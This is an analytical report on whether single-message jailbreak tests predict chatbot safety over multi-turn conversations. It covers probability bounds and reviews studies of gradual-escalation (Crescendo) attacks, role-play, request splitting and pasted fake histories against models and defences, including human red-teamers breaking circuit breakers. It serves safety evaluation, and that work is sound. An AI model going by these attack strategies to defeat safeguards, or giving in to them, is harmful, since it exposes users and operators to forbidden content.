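Another approach uses information from failed attacks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would work, even if it had failed when they tried it. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities to predict how the highest would grow with the number of prompts. In their main experiments, on instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders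 of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which estimated the probabilities from sampled replies, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The shop's testers could do something similar by sampling each of their 1,000 prompts many times, but this would be expensive. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Their method requires being able to run and modify the model, while Eshra and colleagues need only its replies. They estimate how often a reply crosses a modest threshold, generate more prompts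 near those that crossed it, and repeat with a higher threshold. Three steps with a 10% chance each give an estimate of 0.1%. This suits behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of a reply, but when a chatbot refuses to reveal a code word, there may be nothing to measure.

Jones and colleagues assume that users in deployment draw their prompts from the same distribution as testers do. They acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model, and leave the effect of such shifts to later work.

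## What extra assumptions would give an upper bound on conversations?

To turn the shop's 0.3% limit on single messages into a limit on a ten-message conversation, the owner has to assume something about how the chatbot behaves after the first message. The owner could assume that every turn is about as safe as the first, that the chatbot ignores the conversation history, or that some safeguard works whatever the history contains.

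### Safety at every turn

Call a history safe if the chatbot has not failed in it yet. Suppose that after every safe history, including the empty one, and whatever the customer writes next, the conversation stays safe with probability at least p. (Here p is the chance that an attack fails, not the chance that it works.) The probability that all k turns are safe is

P(turn 1 safe) × P(turn 2 safe, given turn 1 was) × … × P(turn k safe, given all earlier turns were).

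Each factor is at least p, so the product is at least p^k, and

v(k) ≤ 1 − p^k.

This is an upper bound on conversations. The turns don't have to be independent, and the customer may choose each message after reading the replies, because the assumption covers every safe history he could produce. Liu and colleagues prove the inequality and call it the naive bound. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability that a conversation stays safe is 0.60 at 10 turns, 0.36 at 20 and 0.08 at 50. To guarantee at least 90% safety, an owner could allow only two turns.

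If p were 0.997, the guaranteed chance of staying safe would be 0.97 over ten turns and 0.86 over fifty. The shop's 0.3% limit does not establish that value of p, for two reasons. It limits an average, while p has to hold for the most effective message. Also, every trial began with an empty history, so even a perfect first-message test would measure the chance of safety only after that history. For the chatbot that refuses the first message and gives in to the second, the only p that holds throughout is zero, and the bound becomes v(k) ≤ 1.

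Measurements show less extreme changes. *SafeDialBench*, which tested models that are now old, found that safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. Part of such a fall may come from the messages, because multi-turn attackers usually save their most dangerous requests for later. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, attributes its multi-turn drop to both longer conversations and stronger attacks. Either cause would mislead a tester who estimated safety over ten turns by raising the first-turn safety rate to the tenth power.

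The definition of a safe history must also cover the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe although no single exchange breaks the rules. If a chatbot gave away its code word letter by letter, a judge that scored each reply separately would measure p as 1, and the bound would imply that the conversation was safe even though it had revealed the word.

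An average can replace the worst case if the attacker's behaviour is fixed. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, bounds the chance of at least one unsafe reply by the sum of the chances at each turn, each averaged over the histories that arise at that turn. Ten turns at 0.3% each therefore give at most 3%. But the histories depend on the attacker, so the averages for one attacker don't bound the risk from another.

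It is also a mistake to multiply average success rates when an attack needs several successes in a row. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that have to pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task. In one example, a hidden coin toss decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds or every attempt fails. If the coin favours the agent 1% of the time, each of two milestones has a measured success rate of 1%. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1%. A customer who has to win two concessions from a chatbot could benefit in the same way if both depend on something that stays fixed throughout the conversation, such as which version of the model he got. The paper's own guarantee, like the naive bound, requires a cap on the success probability after every complete history.

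### Multi-Turn Certified Robustness

Because p^k shrinks so quickly, Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a chatbot that would support a better guarantee. Their framework, Multi-Turn Certified Robustness, uses an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers, to represent each conversation as a point in space, with similar conversations close together. Part of the space is safe and the rest is unsafe. A safe conversation's *margin* is its distance from the unsafe part. At each turn, the attacker sees where the conversation is and picks a message, the chatbot replies, and the point moves.

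The naive bound assumes the worst per-turn probability at every turn, although an attacker may be able to reach the worst situation only occasionally. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the safe conversations into clusters called modes. For each mode, they take the lowest probability that a conversation stays safe and stays in the mode. For each possible move between modes, they take the lowest probability that the move is safe. They then multiply these probabilities along each route through the modes, and the smallest product is a new lower bound on safety.

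In their example, a conversation has 20 turns and three moves between modes. Staying in a mode is 98% safe and moving is 70% safe, so the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. They compare this with a naive bound of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The two bounds are inconsistent, because the naive p is the lowest probability of safety in any safe state and can't be 0.9 if some moves are only 70% safe. With p = 0.7 the naive bound would be 0.0008, so the example understates the possible gain. But the gain depends on the limit of three moves. An attacker who could force a move at every turn would reduce the guarantee to 0.7²⁰.

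The other property is *safety persistence*. A chatbot has it, with parameters α and β, if from every safe point and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next point is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the old margin. All k turns are then safe with probability at least β^k. Liu and colleagues claim that this improves on the naive bound whenever β is greater than p.

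Under the paper's definitions, β can't be greater than p. The event that defines persistence includes the next point being safe, so a chatbot with persistence β stays safe with probability at least β from every safe point, against every permitted message. Since p is the lowest of these probabilities, p ≥ β and p^k ≥ β^k. Persistence is a stricter requirement than per-turn safety, but its guarantee is never better. To show the value of persistence, the paper compares a chatbot with β = 0.98, which it certifies for five turns at 90% safety, with one that has p = 0.9 and is certified for one turn. But any chatbot with β = 0.98 has a p of at least 0.98, so the naive bound also certifies it for five turns.

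The reported estimates for Llama 2 7B contradict the definitions as well, with β at 0.79 and p at 0.78. A difference of 0.01 could be sampling error, but the method for estimating β has a more basic problem. β is estimated by sampling 100 pairs of history and message in each mode, counting how often the conversation stays safe with enough margin, and taking the lower end of a confidence interval. The result describes an average over the sampled pairs and can't show that every safe history has the property.

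Their best figures come from a theorem that combines modes with persistence. According to its proof, the combined bound is the bound from modes alone multiplied by β once for each move between modes. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't exceed the bound from modes alone. For Llama 2, however, they report combined bounds of 0.36 at five turns and 0.13 at ten, against 0.34 and 0.11 from modes alone. The theorem therefore doesn't support the higher combined figures.

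The guarantee covers only small edits, such as "lok" for "lock", even where the mathematics is sound. An attacker who can hold a conversation will normally change what he asks for, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal result doesn't cover this.

They tested six models on 150 harmful requests about violence, illegal activities and hate speech. To imitate Crescendo, a gradual attack, they wrote ten message sequences for each category. One opens with a question about home improvement, moves on to how locks work and what tools people use on them, and ends with a plain request for a lock-picking tutorial. The table compares the guaranteed probability that a conversation stays safe with the share of conversations that stayed safe under this attack.

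| Model | Naive bound, 5 turns | Modes and persistence, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Modes and persistence, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 62% | 0.18 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
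| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |

Measured safety was above the guarantee everywhere, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the bounds hold. This is weak support because the guarantee is for the strongest permitted attacker, and a mild attack would leave measured safety above the guarantee even if the guarantee were too high. The attack sequences they used don't respond to the model's replies, and Liu and colleagues describe these sequences as weaker than the original Crescendo.

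The experiments also include an optimistic reference figure, the *highest* per-turn safety in any state raised to the power k. According to the paper, this isn't a valid bound. A tester who measured safety in one favourable situation, such as an empty history, and assumed that it lasts would be doing something similar. At five turns, the figure was 3 to 5 percentage points above the measured safety for all six models. Each difference is within the noise, since 100 trials at 55% give a 95% interval of about ±10 points (the paper gives ±5 at most), but all six are in the same direction.

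In the Llama 2 results, 66% of conversations stayed safe for five turns when the attack consisted only of small typing errors. If every further block of five turns had been equally risky, 44% would have stayed safe for ten turns, 29% for 15 and 19% for 20. The measured shares were higher, at 49%, 38% and 30%. A likely reason is that some requests rarely succeed however often the attacker repeats them, as in the retry experiments on single prompts. Assuming a constant per-turn risk therefore overestimates the risk here, but it underestimates the risk in SafeDialBench, where safety fell sharply in late turns, so a developer can't count on the error always being on the safe side.

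All of these numbers depend on a crude judge. By default, it counts a reply as safe if the reply matches a refusal pattern such as "I cannot", and as unsafe if the reply contains a listed phrase such as "how to make" or "bomb" without a refusal. It would therefore pass a reply that began "I cannot recommend this" and then gave full instructions, and fail an innocent recipe that included "how to make". Liu and colleagues also tried a trained classifier on Llama 2, which lowered the five-turn guarantee from 0.36 to 0.33 and raised the measured safety from 55% to 59%. This comparison doesn't show that the keyword rule correctly identifies harmful replies, because two judges can produce similar overall rates while flagging different replies.

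### A chatbot that forgets

Liu and colleagues also prove that p^k is the best possible guarantee if per-turn safety is the only assumption. Their example is a chatbot whose state at each turn is a new random number between 0 and 1, regardless of the history or the attacker's message. The state is safe if the number is at most p. Each turn is therefore safe with probability p, independently of the others, so all k turns are safe with probability exactly p^k.

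A more realistic forgetful chatbot would still read the newest message. Its success probability at each turn is then at most v(1), whatever the customer wrote earlier. If the random choices in its replies are independent, the customer can do no better than to send the most effective prompt every time, which gives

v(k) = 1 − (1 − v(1))^k.

For this chatbot, a conversation is a series of single-turn attempts, and worst-case success in a single turn determines worst-case success over the conversation. A clean test doesn't measure that single-turn worst case. The formula requires a judge who counts a success only when a single reply reveals the word. Otherwise the customer could succeed by collecting the letters one by one, since he remembers the conversation even if the chatbot doesn't.

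Developers can easily build such a chatbot by sending the model only the operator's instructions and the newest message. It would be less convenient for customers, because someone who asks about a jacket and then writes "do you have it in blue?" would have to mention the jacket again. An attacker could also paste an invented conversation into his one message. The formula would still hold, since v(1) covers every possible message, but single-turn tests would have to include pasted conversations.

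### A guarantee over every message list

Suppose a developer could prove that for *every* input a chat model can receive, including the conversation history, the chance of a forbidden reply is at most ε. Then each turn fails with probability at most ε, and the chance of at least one failure in k turns is at most kε. The developer would not have to decide which histories are safe or whether an attacker could reach them.

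The guarantee needed depends on who can write the conversation history. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that consumer products such as ChatGPT usually don't let users write the model's side of a conversation. Through an API that allows this, such as Anthropic's, an attacker can send an invented ten-turn history in a single request. A guarantee limited to histories the model produced would not cover that request, but a guarantee over every input would.

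Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a guarantee of this type for chatbots with a narrow subject, such as customer support. Their system, VALID, adds a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which is trained only on text about the chatbot's subject and never sees the user's input. When the main model proposes a reply of N tokens, VALID divides the main model's probability for that reply by the guide's. If the ratio is at most 2^(cN), where c is a threshold set by the developer, the user gets the reply. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to R times, and if every proposal fails, VALID declines to answer.

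Whatever the input x, the probability that the user receives a particular reply y is then limited by

P(y | x) ≤ R × 2^(cN) × G(y),

where G(y) is the probability the guide gives to y. A reply gets through only if the main model's probability for it was at most 2^(cN) times the guide's, and there are at most R attempts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on x. An attacker can therefore choose any input, including a long conversation with invented replies, without raising the limit.

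In one of the paper's examples, the main model gives each token of a reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on-topic and 0.01 if it is off-topic. With c = 1, a ten-token on-topic reply just passes, while an off-topic one fails because the ratio of the main model's probability to the guide's is 10¹⁰, above the threshold of 2¹⁰. An attacker might find an input that lowers the main model's probability for the off-topic reply enough for it to pass, but the user would then receive that exact reply with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁷ per try.

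That tiny number applies to one exact string of words. A forbidden answer can be phrased in an enormous number of ways, and the chance of receiving at least one of them could be much larger than the chance of receiving any particular one. Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the limits is impractical because nobody can list all forbidden replies, so they report the highest limit for any reply in a finite collection of off-topic texts. They estimate that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one reply from such a collection per year needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹.

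The approach also requires a subject narrow enough for a small guide to learn. The paper's experiments cover Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions, and the Shakespeare guide has only 34 million parameters. A general assistant has to discuss chemistry with students but not with someone building a weapon, and a guide that learned ordinary chemistry might assign the forbidden answer a fairly high probability.

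### Which assumption could a developer check?

The forgetful chatbot is the easiest to verify. The shop's programmer can read the code and confirm that each request contains only the instructions and the newest message. The programmer also needs to check that no other feature brings the history back, such as conversation storage on the provider's servers or notes from the customer's earlier visits.

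A safeguard that works for every input can sometimes be verified in the same way. A filter that deletes the exact code word from every reply doesn't read the history, so no history can disable it. Reading its few lines of code is enough to see that the exact word will never appear in a reply, and that the filter won't catch the word spelled backwards or spread over several replies. VALID's inequality is also a proof of this kind, if the software calculates the probabilities correctly. The developer still has to judge whether the set of forbidden replies resembles what an attacker would want.

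Per-turn safety after every safe history is the most useful assumption for an ordinary chatbot. A single counterexample would refute it, but no test can verify it because there are far too many histories to try. Testers can prepare a sample of histories and start attacks from those. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse such tests for agents, where evaluators start each run from a prepared milestone. Their result relies on what they call the transport assumption, that the success rates measured from these milestones are upper bounds on the rates in every situation the agent reaches by itself. They stress that the test doesn't check this assumption.

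Even with that assumption, the conclusion depends on how much progress the attacker keeps after a failure. The researchers reanalyse a published record in which Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record limits the chance of completing the task to 1% for up to 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. A customer in a chat is often closer to the second case, because a refusal doesn't remove earlier concessions from the history.

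A developer might try to enforce per-turn safety with a filter like the one in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025), which tracks the state of a conversation and blocks messages that would take it out of the safe region. The method comes from control engineering, where it keeps machines within safe limits. For a chatbot, though, both the filter and the model of how conversations develop are learned from data, so any guarantee holds for real conversations only as far as the learned model describes them correctly.

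For a stated type of attacker, the developer can test whole conversations instead of individual turns. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) build a network of questions from HarmBench requests, linking those with similar meanings, and use it to generate random conversations. In one version, the simulated attacker moves closer to the forbidden topic after an answer and further away after a refusal. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of conversations that produce a catastrophic reply. For the worst model tested, the lower end of the interval was as high as 70%. The interval applies only to the chosen distribution of conversations, so it doesn't limit the worst case. Wang and colleagues chose to measure an average because they argue that some conversation will defeat any model, so asking whether one exists wouldn't help compare models.

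*Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for such tests. One of its examples specifies a three-turn conversation and passes the full history to the model at each turn, and testers can make the next question depend on the last reply. They still have to decide how the simulated person behaves. Angell and colleagues likewise note that extending their method for rare failures to conversations would require a model of how users respond to the replies.

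The rule of three also works with a whole conversation as one trial. If 59 independent ten-turn conversations with a simulated attacker are all clean, the owner can put an upper bound of 5% on that attacker's success rate at 95% confidence. The naive bound gives the same 5% only if the per-turn failure rate is at most 0.51%, and showing that takes about 585 clean messages from each kind of history the test has to cover. The two tests use about the same number of messages if one kind of history is enough, but testing whole conversations takes only about a tenth as many if each of the ten turns needs its own test.

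Records of whole conversations can also show whether the risk per turn is constant. *SaFeR-Steer* follows conversations through eight turns using the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics. At each turn, the tester calculates what share of the conversations that are still safe stay safe, then multiplies it by the shares from earlier turns. This is the naive bound's product with a separately measured value for each turn in place of p. If the share falls in later turns, the first-turn figure was too optimistic for this attacker, and the shop could end conversations before the turn at which the share drops.

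## Do single-turn scores predict how models do in conversation?

The shop's owner can't test the chatbot after every possible conversation history, but a prediction may be enough. If models that resist single-message attacks usually resist attacks over a conversation too, a clean single-turn result is a reason to choose one chatbot over another, even though it doesn't establish a maximum failure rate in conversation. Researchers have studied this by attacking the same models with both single messages and conversations.

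### Defences with near-clean scores

By mid-2024, several research groups had published defences that held automated single-turn attacks to success rates near zero. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced human testers attacked four recent defences, all starting from Llama 3 8B, through a chat interface. RR, also known as circuit breakers, retrains the model so that its internal activations change when it starts to produce harmful content. CYGNET is a commercial product based on the same idea. LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful reply.

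A tester had 30 minutes to obtain a harmful answer to one of 240 HarmBench requests and could send any number of messages. If the first attempt only partly succeeded, a second tester started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected the result, a third did. GPT-4o made the final check. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks that each send a single message. They also calculated a combined rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the six worked. Two of the automated attacks used the model's internals, which the human testers couldn't see. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each kind of attack succeeded.

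| Defence | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| CYGNET | 0.0 (inventors' test) | 0.0 (inventors' test) | 70.4 |

The paper's summary reports that humans succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. This is true of LAT and CYGNET. Automated attacks also beat RR less than 10% of the time, but human testers succeeded against it only about half the time, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. CYGNET's scores of zero come from its developers' own experiments, perhaps with different system prompts, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human figure. Even so, a buyer who expected those zeros to hold in conversation would have been badly wrong. CYGNET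 also did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people.

Conversation explains only part of the gap between programs and people. Up to three people worked on each request, and the programs had different limits. About 8% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took only one message, so some of the human advantage came from people writing better single messages than the programs did.

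The testers' comments also suggest that models that refuse the same first message may respond very differently to the next one, which a single-turn test can't measure. Once RR started to write gibberish in response to a suspicious topic, the tester had to go back or start over. LAT was also hard to persuade after a refusal. Testers could often persuade DERTA to comply after it refused, and it had the highest human attack success rate of the four.

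In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues attacked the RR model with an automated version of Crescendo. They chose ten forbidden goals that the model refused to help with when asked directly. For each goal, an attacking model made 20 attempts, each with up to ten turns and ten chances to withdraw a message and try another. A scoring model counted 54.2% of the attempts as successful, slightly less than for the original Llama model without the defence. The inventors of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% across a range of single-turn attacks not used in training.

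The two figures come from separate experiments with different requests, attacks and judges, so the ratio between them means little. The 200 attempts are also clustered within only ten goals, so they count as far fewer independent trials. The scoring model sometimes disagreed with the researchers' own definition of success. But human testers reached 51.7% against the same RR model, which makes a rate of around one half more believable.

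Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined why the defence failed. Using only single-turn exchanges, they trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activations whether it was processing a harmful or a harmless reply. On new single-turn exchanges, the classifier was right 99.9% of the time. They then took the harmful final replies from five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had carried out by hand, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. As the history grew longer, the classifier labelled fewer of the words in the same reply as harmful, and the share usually fell sharply once one earlier turn was included. The researchers suggest that circuit breakers, which also learn to recognise harm from single exchanges, may miss it in conversations for the same reason, though five conversations are a small sample.

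They also pasted the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single message, and the attack generally still worked. The RR model was therefore vulnerable to single messages as well, which was not apparent from its low average of 3.8%. The researchers don't consider the pasted version a practical attack, because the attacker has to write the model's side of the conversation.

These defences are a hard case for prediction because their inventors tuned them on single-turn examples or chose them for their single-turn scores. Once people have worked to improve a score, it becomes a weaker predictor of anything else. Developers of ordinary commercial models have more varied aims, so those models' single-turn and multi-turn results may agree better.

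### Eight open models

Cisco has published two studies that test the same models with both single prompts and conversations. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. For the conversations, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to write the messages, adapt them to the replies, and judge the result. They gave it 96 harmful aims and five strategies: gradual escalation, splitting a request into harmless parts, role-play, misleading context, and rewording a request after a refusal.

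| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35 | 54.20 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42 | 48.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70 | 86.18 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33 | 25.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97 | 92.78 |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.1% in single-turn tests to 64.2% in multi-turn tests. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but in their table it ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

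A *rank correlation* measures how far two lists put the same items in the same order. Rank the n models by each score, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. Spearman's version is

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

which gives 1 if the orders agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these eight models it is about 0.62, with an adjustment for the tie at 6.35%. Comparing the models two at a time gives a more concrete figure. Leaving out the tied pair, there are 27 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower single-turn rate also had the lower multi-turn rate.

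Gemma accounts for most of the disagreement, and without it the correlation rises to 0.83. Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's small gap to Google's emphasis on safety. But this version of Gemma had only about a billion parameters, and single prompts jailbroke it more often than they did four of the other models. It may have been too weak to follow a long manipulation or to write an answer that counted as harmful.

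### Fifteen closed models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang published a larger study of models that developers offer only through their own services. It covers four models from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, one from Google, three from Amazon and two configurations of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which they count as separate models. They sent each of the 15 the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, using the same five strategies as before. For nine of the models, the text of their report gives both the single-turn and multi-turn rates, or one rate and the difference.

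| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) | Rank, single-turn | Rank, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | 4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | 5 | 7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | 7 | 9 |
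| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | 8 | 5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | 9 | 6 |

For these nine, the squared differences in rank add up to 72, so

r = 1 − 6 × 72 / (9 × 80) = 0.4.

If the two scores were unrelated, nine models would still show a correlation of 0.4 or more about one time in seven. The model with the lower single-turn rate also had the lower multi-turn rate in 23 of 36 pairs (64%), so choosing between two of these models by single-turn score would have worked somewhat better than tossing a coin. The worst mistake would have been choosing Gemini 3 Pro over Nova Lite. Gemini's single-turn rate was less than a third of Nova Lite's, but its multi-turn rate was two and a half times as high.

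The nine models leave out several that did well in both tests, so the correlation of 0.4 is probably too low for the whole group. The other four Claude models had single-turn rates between 2.19% and 3.64% and multi-turn rates between 12.97% and 16.20%. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, and their single-turn rates were within 15 points of these. Every order that fits these limits gives a correlation between about 0.3 and 0.7 for all 15 models, so the relationship is positive but loose.

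Even with exact rates for every model, the models' ranking would depend partly on chance. With about 466 attacks on each model, a measured rate of 11% has a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points. Eight of the models have multi-turn rates between 7.9% and 16.2%, and several of them could swap places if Cisco ran the test again. The big differences between models are much too large to be chance. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn performance is an unreliable proxy for resilience in conversation, which is fair on these data if "unreliable" doesn't mean "uninformative".

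Amazon's three Nova models account for most of the disagreement. Their rates were 26 to 35 points lower in conversation than on single prompts, while every other model in the table had a higher rate in conversation. The correlation among the other six models is 0.89. The Nova models should still be included, because nobody could have known beforehand that they would be the exceptions, and the next exception may come from another company.

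The falls probably happened because the Nova models are weak against prompts that the multi-turn attacker didn't use. As with Llama-3.1-8B, they don't mean that the models are safer in conversation, because an attacker can open with any single prompt that worked. Cisco's researchers picked the single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates. Across all models, the most effective techniques included Imposter AI, which succeeded 37.5% of the time, and soft paraphrasing, which succeeded 29.2% of the time. An attacking program that escalates gradually or plays a role may never send messages like these.

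The two configurations of Grok are the same model with reasoning turned off or on. With reasoning on, the model works through a request before it answers. The single-turn rate fell from 34.15% without reasoning to 23.98% with it, and the multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. A developer who tested only single prompts would have correctly predicted that the multi-turn rate would fall, but would have seen less than a quarter of the improvement in percentage points. The comparison doesn't establish that reasoning itself caused the improvement, since a provider may change other things along with that setting.

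### Predicting a rank and bounding a rate

A rank correlation doesn't measure how high the rates are. In the table of defences, RR, LAT and DERTA rank in the same order under the combined automated attacks as under the human testers, so the correlation for those three is 1. Yet the attack success rate against RR rose from 8.3% with the automated attacks to 51.7% with the human testers. The correlation would still be 1 if the human testers had succeeded against RR 90% of the time, as long as the order stayed the same.

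The reverse can happen too. Suppose ten chatbots all have multi-turn rates between 0% and 1%, in an order unrelated to their single-turn rates. The correlation is zero, but because the ten multi-turn rates are all low, the owner could still say with some confidence that an eleventh chatbot of the same kind would have a low multi-turn rate too.

So the owner could look at the multi-turn rates Cisco found for models with low single-turn rates. At least seven of the 15 closed models had single-turn rates below 5%, and these seven had multi-turn rates from 11.16% to 24.68%. If an eighth model comes from the same population, so that each of the eight is equally likely to have the highest multi-turn rate, the chance that its rate exceeds 24.68% is one in eight. By the same reasoning, the owner would need 19 such models to get a limit that holds 95% of the time, and that limit would be the highest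 of their multi-turn rates.

This statistical limit is real but narrow, because it applies only to the rate that Cisco's attacker would reach against the new model, and a better attacker may reach a far higher one. The assumption about the population is also doubtful, because five of the seven models are from Anthropic and the other two are from OpenAI. The open-weight models show how much the population matters. GPT-OSS-20b and Phi-4 both had a single-turn rate of 6.35%, not far above GPT-5.2's 4.74%, but their multi-turn rates were 39.66% and 54.20%, compared with 23.50% for GPT-5.2. The prompts and the attacking model may also have changed between the studies, which is another reason not to apply a prediction from one to the other.

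GPT-OSS-20b and Phi-4 also had identical single-turn rates, but their multi-turn rates differed by more than 14 points, so no formula based only on the single-turn rate could have predicted both multi-turn rates.

There is no basis for estimating a model's rate in conversation by multiplying its single-turn rate by a fixed factor. In the two studies, the ratio of the conversation rate to the single-turn rate runs from about 0.2 to nine. It tends to be higher when the single-turn rate is lower, as one would expect if attacks in conversation succeed for reasons that single prompts don't test. For a model with a single-turn rate of exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. The shop's testers had no successes in 1,000 prompts, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% by the rule of three. The owner can't multiply that limit by nine, GPT-5.4's ratio and the largest among the closed models in the table,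 to conclude that at most 2.7% of conversations will go wrong.

None of Cisco's 23 tests produced a clean single-turn result. The lowest rate was Claude Opus 4.5's 2.19%, or about 44 successful prompts out of 2,006. An owner whose model had a clean result therefore has to extrapolate beyond these data. CYGNET and the circuit-breaker model are closer to that owner's position, and their multi-turn rates were above 50%, although both are research-era defences on a small model that is now old. GPT-6 Astra, a current flagship, had near-clean results in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Those results agreed closely, but only because the attacks were weak, as SEMA-Auto's much higher rates showed.

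The studies support using single-turn scores for a first rough sorting. In the two Cisco tables, no model with a single-turn rate under 8% was among the worst in its group for conversations. The two clearest exceptions to the overall pattern, Nova 2 Lite and Gemma-3-1B, did better in conversation than expected from their single-turn scores. For an owner choosing between models, that is less dangerous than a model with excellent single-turn scores that fails in conversation, as CYGNET did. If buyers come to rely on single-turn scores, developers will have more reason to train for them, and models like CYGNET will presumably become more common.

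### What the Cisco figures leave open

Conley and Chang used different material for their single-turn and multi-turn tests. The single prompts combine harmful requests with known jailbreak templates, while the multi-turn attacks start from a harmful aim and let an attacking program choose how to pursue it. Cisco's public leaderboard uses the same five conversation strategies, and it sorts single prompts into 21 types of content and conversations into 96 categories, from forest exploitation to workplace bias. A model may score worse in conversation partly because the conversations cover subjects where its safeguards are weaker. The two formats also overlap to some extent, because the leaderboard's single-turn techniques include Crescendo and Jigsaw Puzzle, which began as multi-turn attacks and presumably appear there condensed into one message.

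Attack success varied much more by subject than by strategy. Across the 15 closed models, attacks in the murder category succeeded 61.33% of the time, and those involving bomb threats 3.70%. Each model faced only about five attacks per category, too few to identify any one model's weak points. Averaged over all models, success rates by strategy ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But within every strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart, so a model can be unusually vulnerable to one strategy without its overall multi-turn rate showing it.

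The multi-turn rate is also the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations, so Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% is a per-attack figure. The test had 1,456 conversations with about 4.8 attacks in each. If attacks within a conversation succeeded independently, about 43% of Claude Opus 4.5's conversations would contain at least one success. If successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, the share would be closer to 11%. A single prompt got one try, so part of every gap may come from the extra attempts rather than from the conversation itself.

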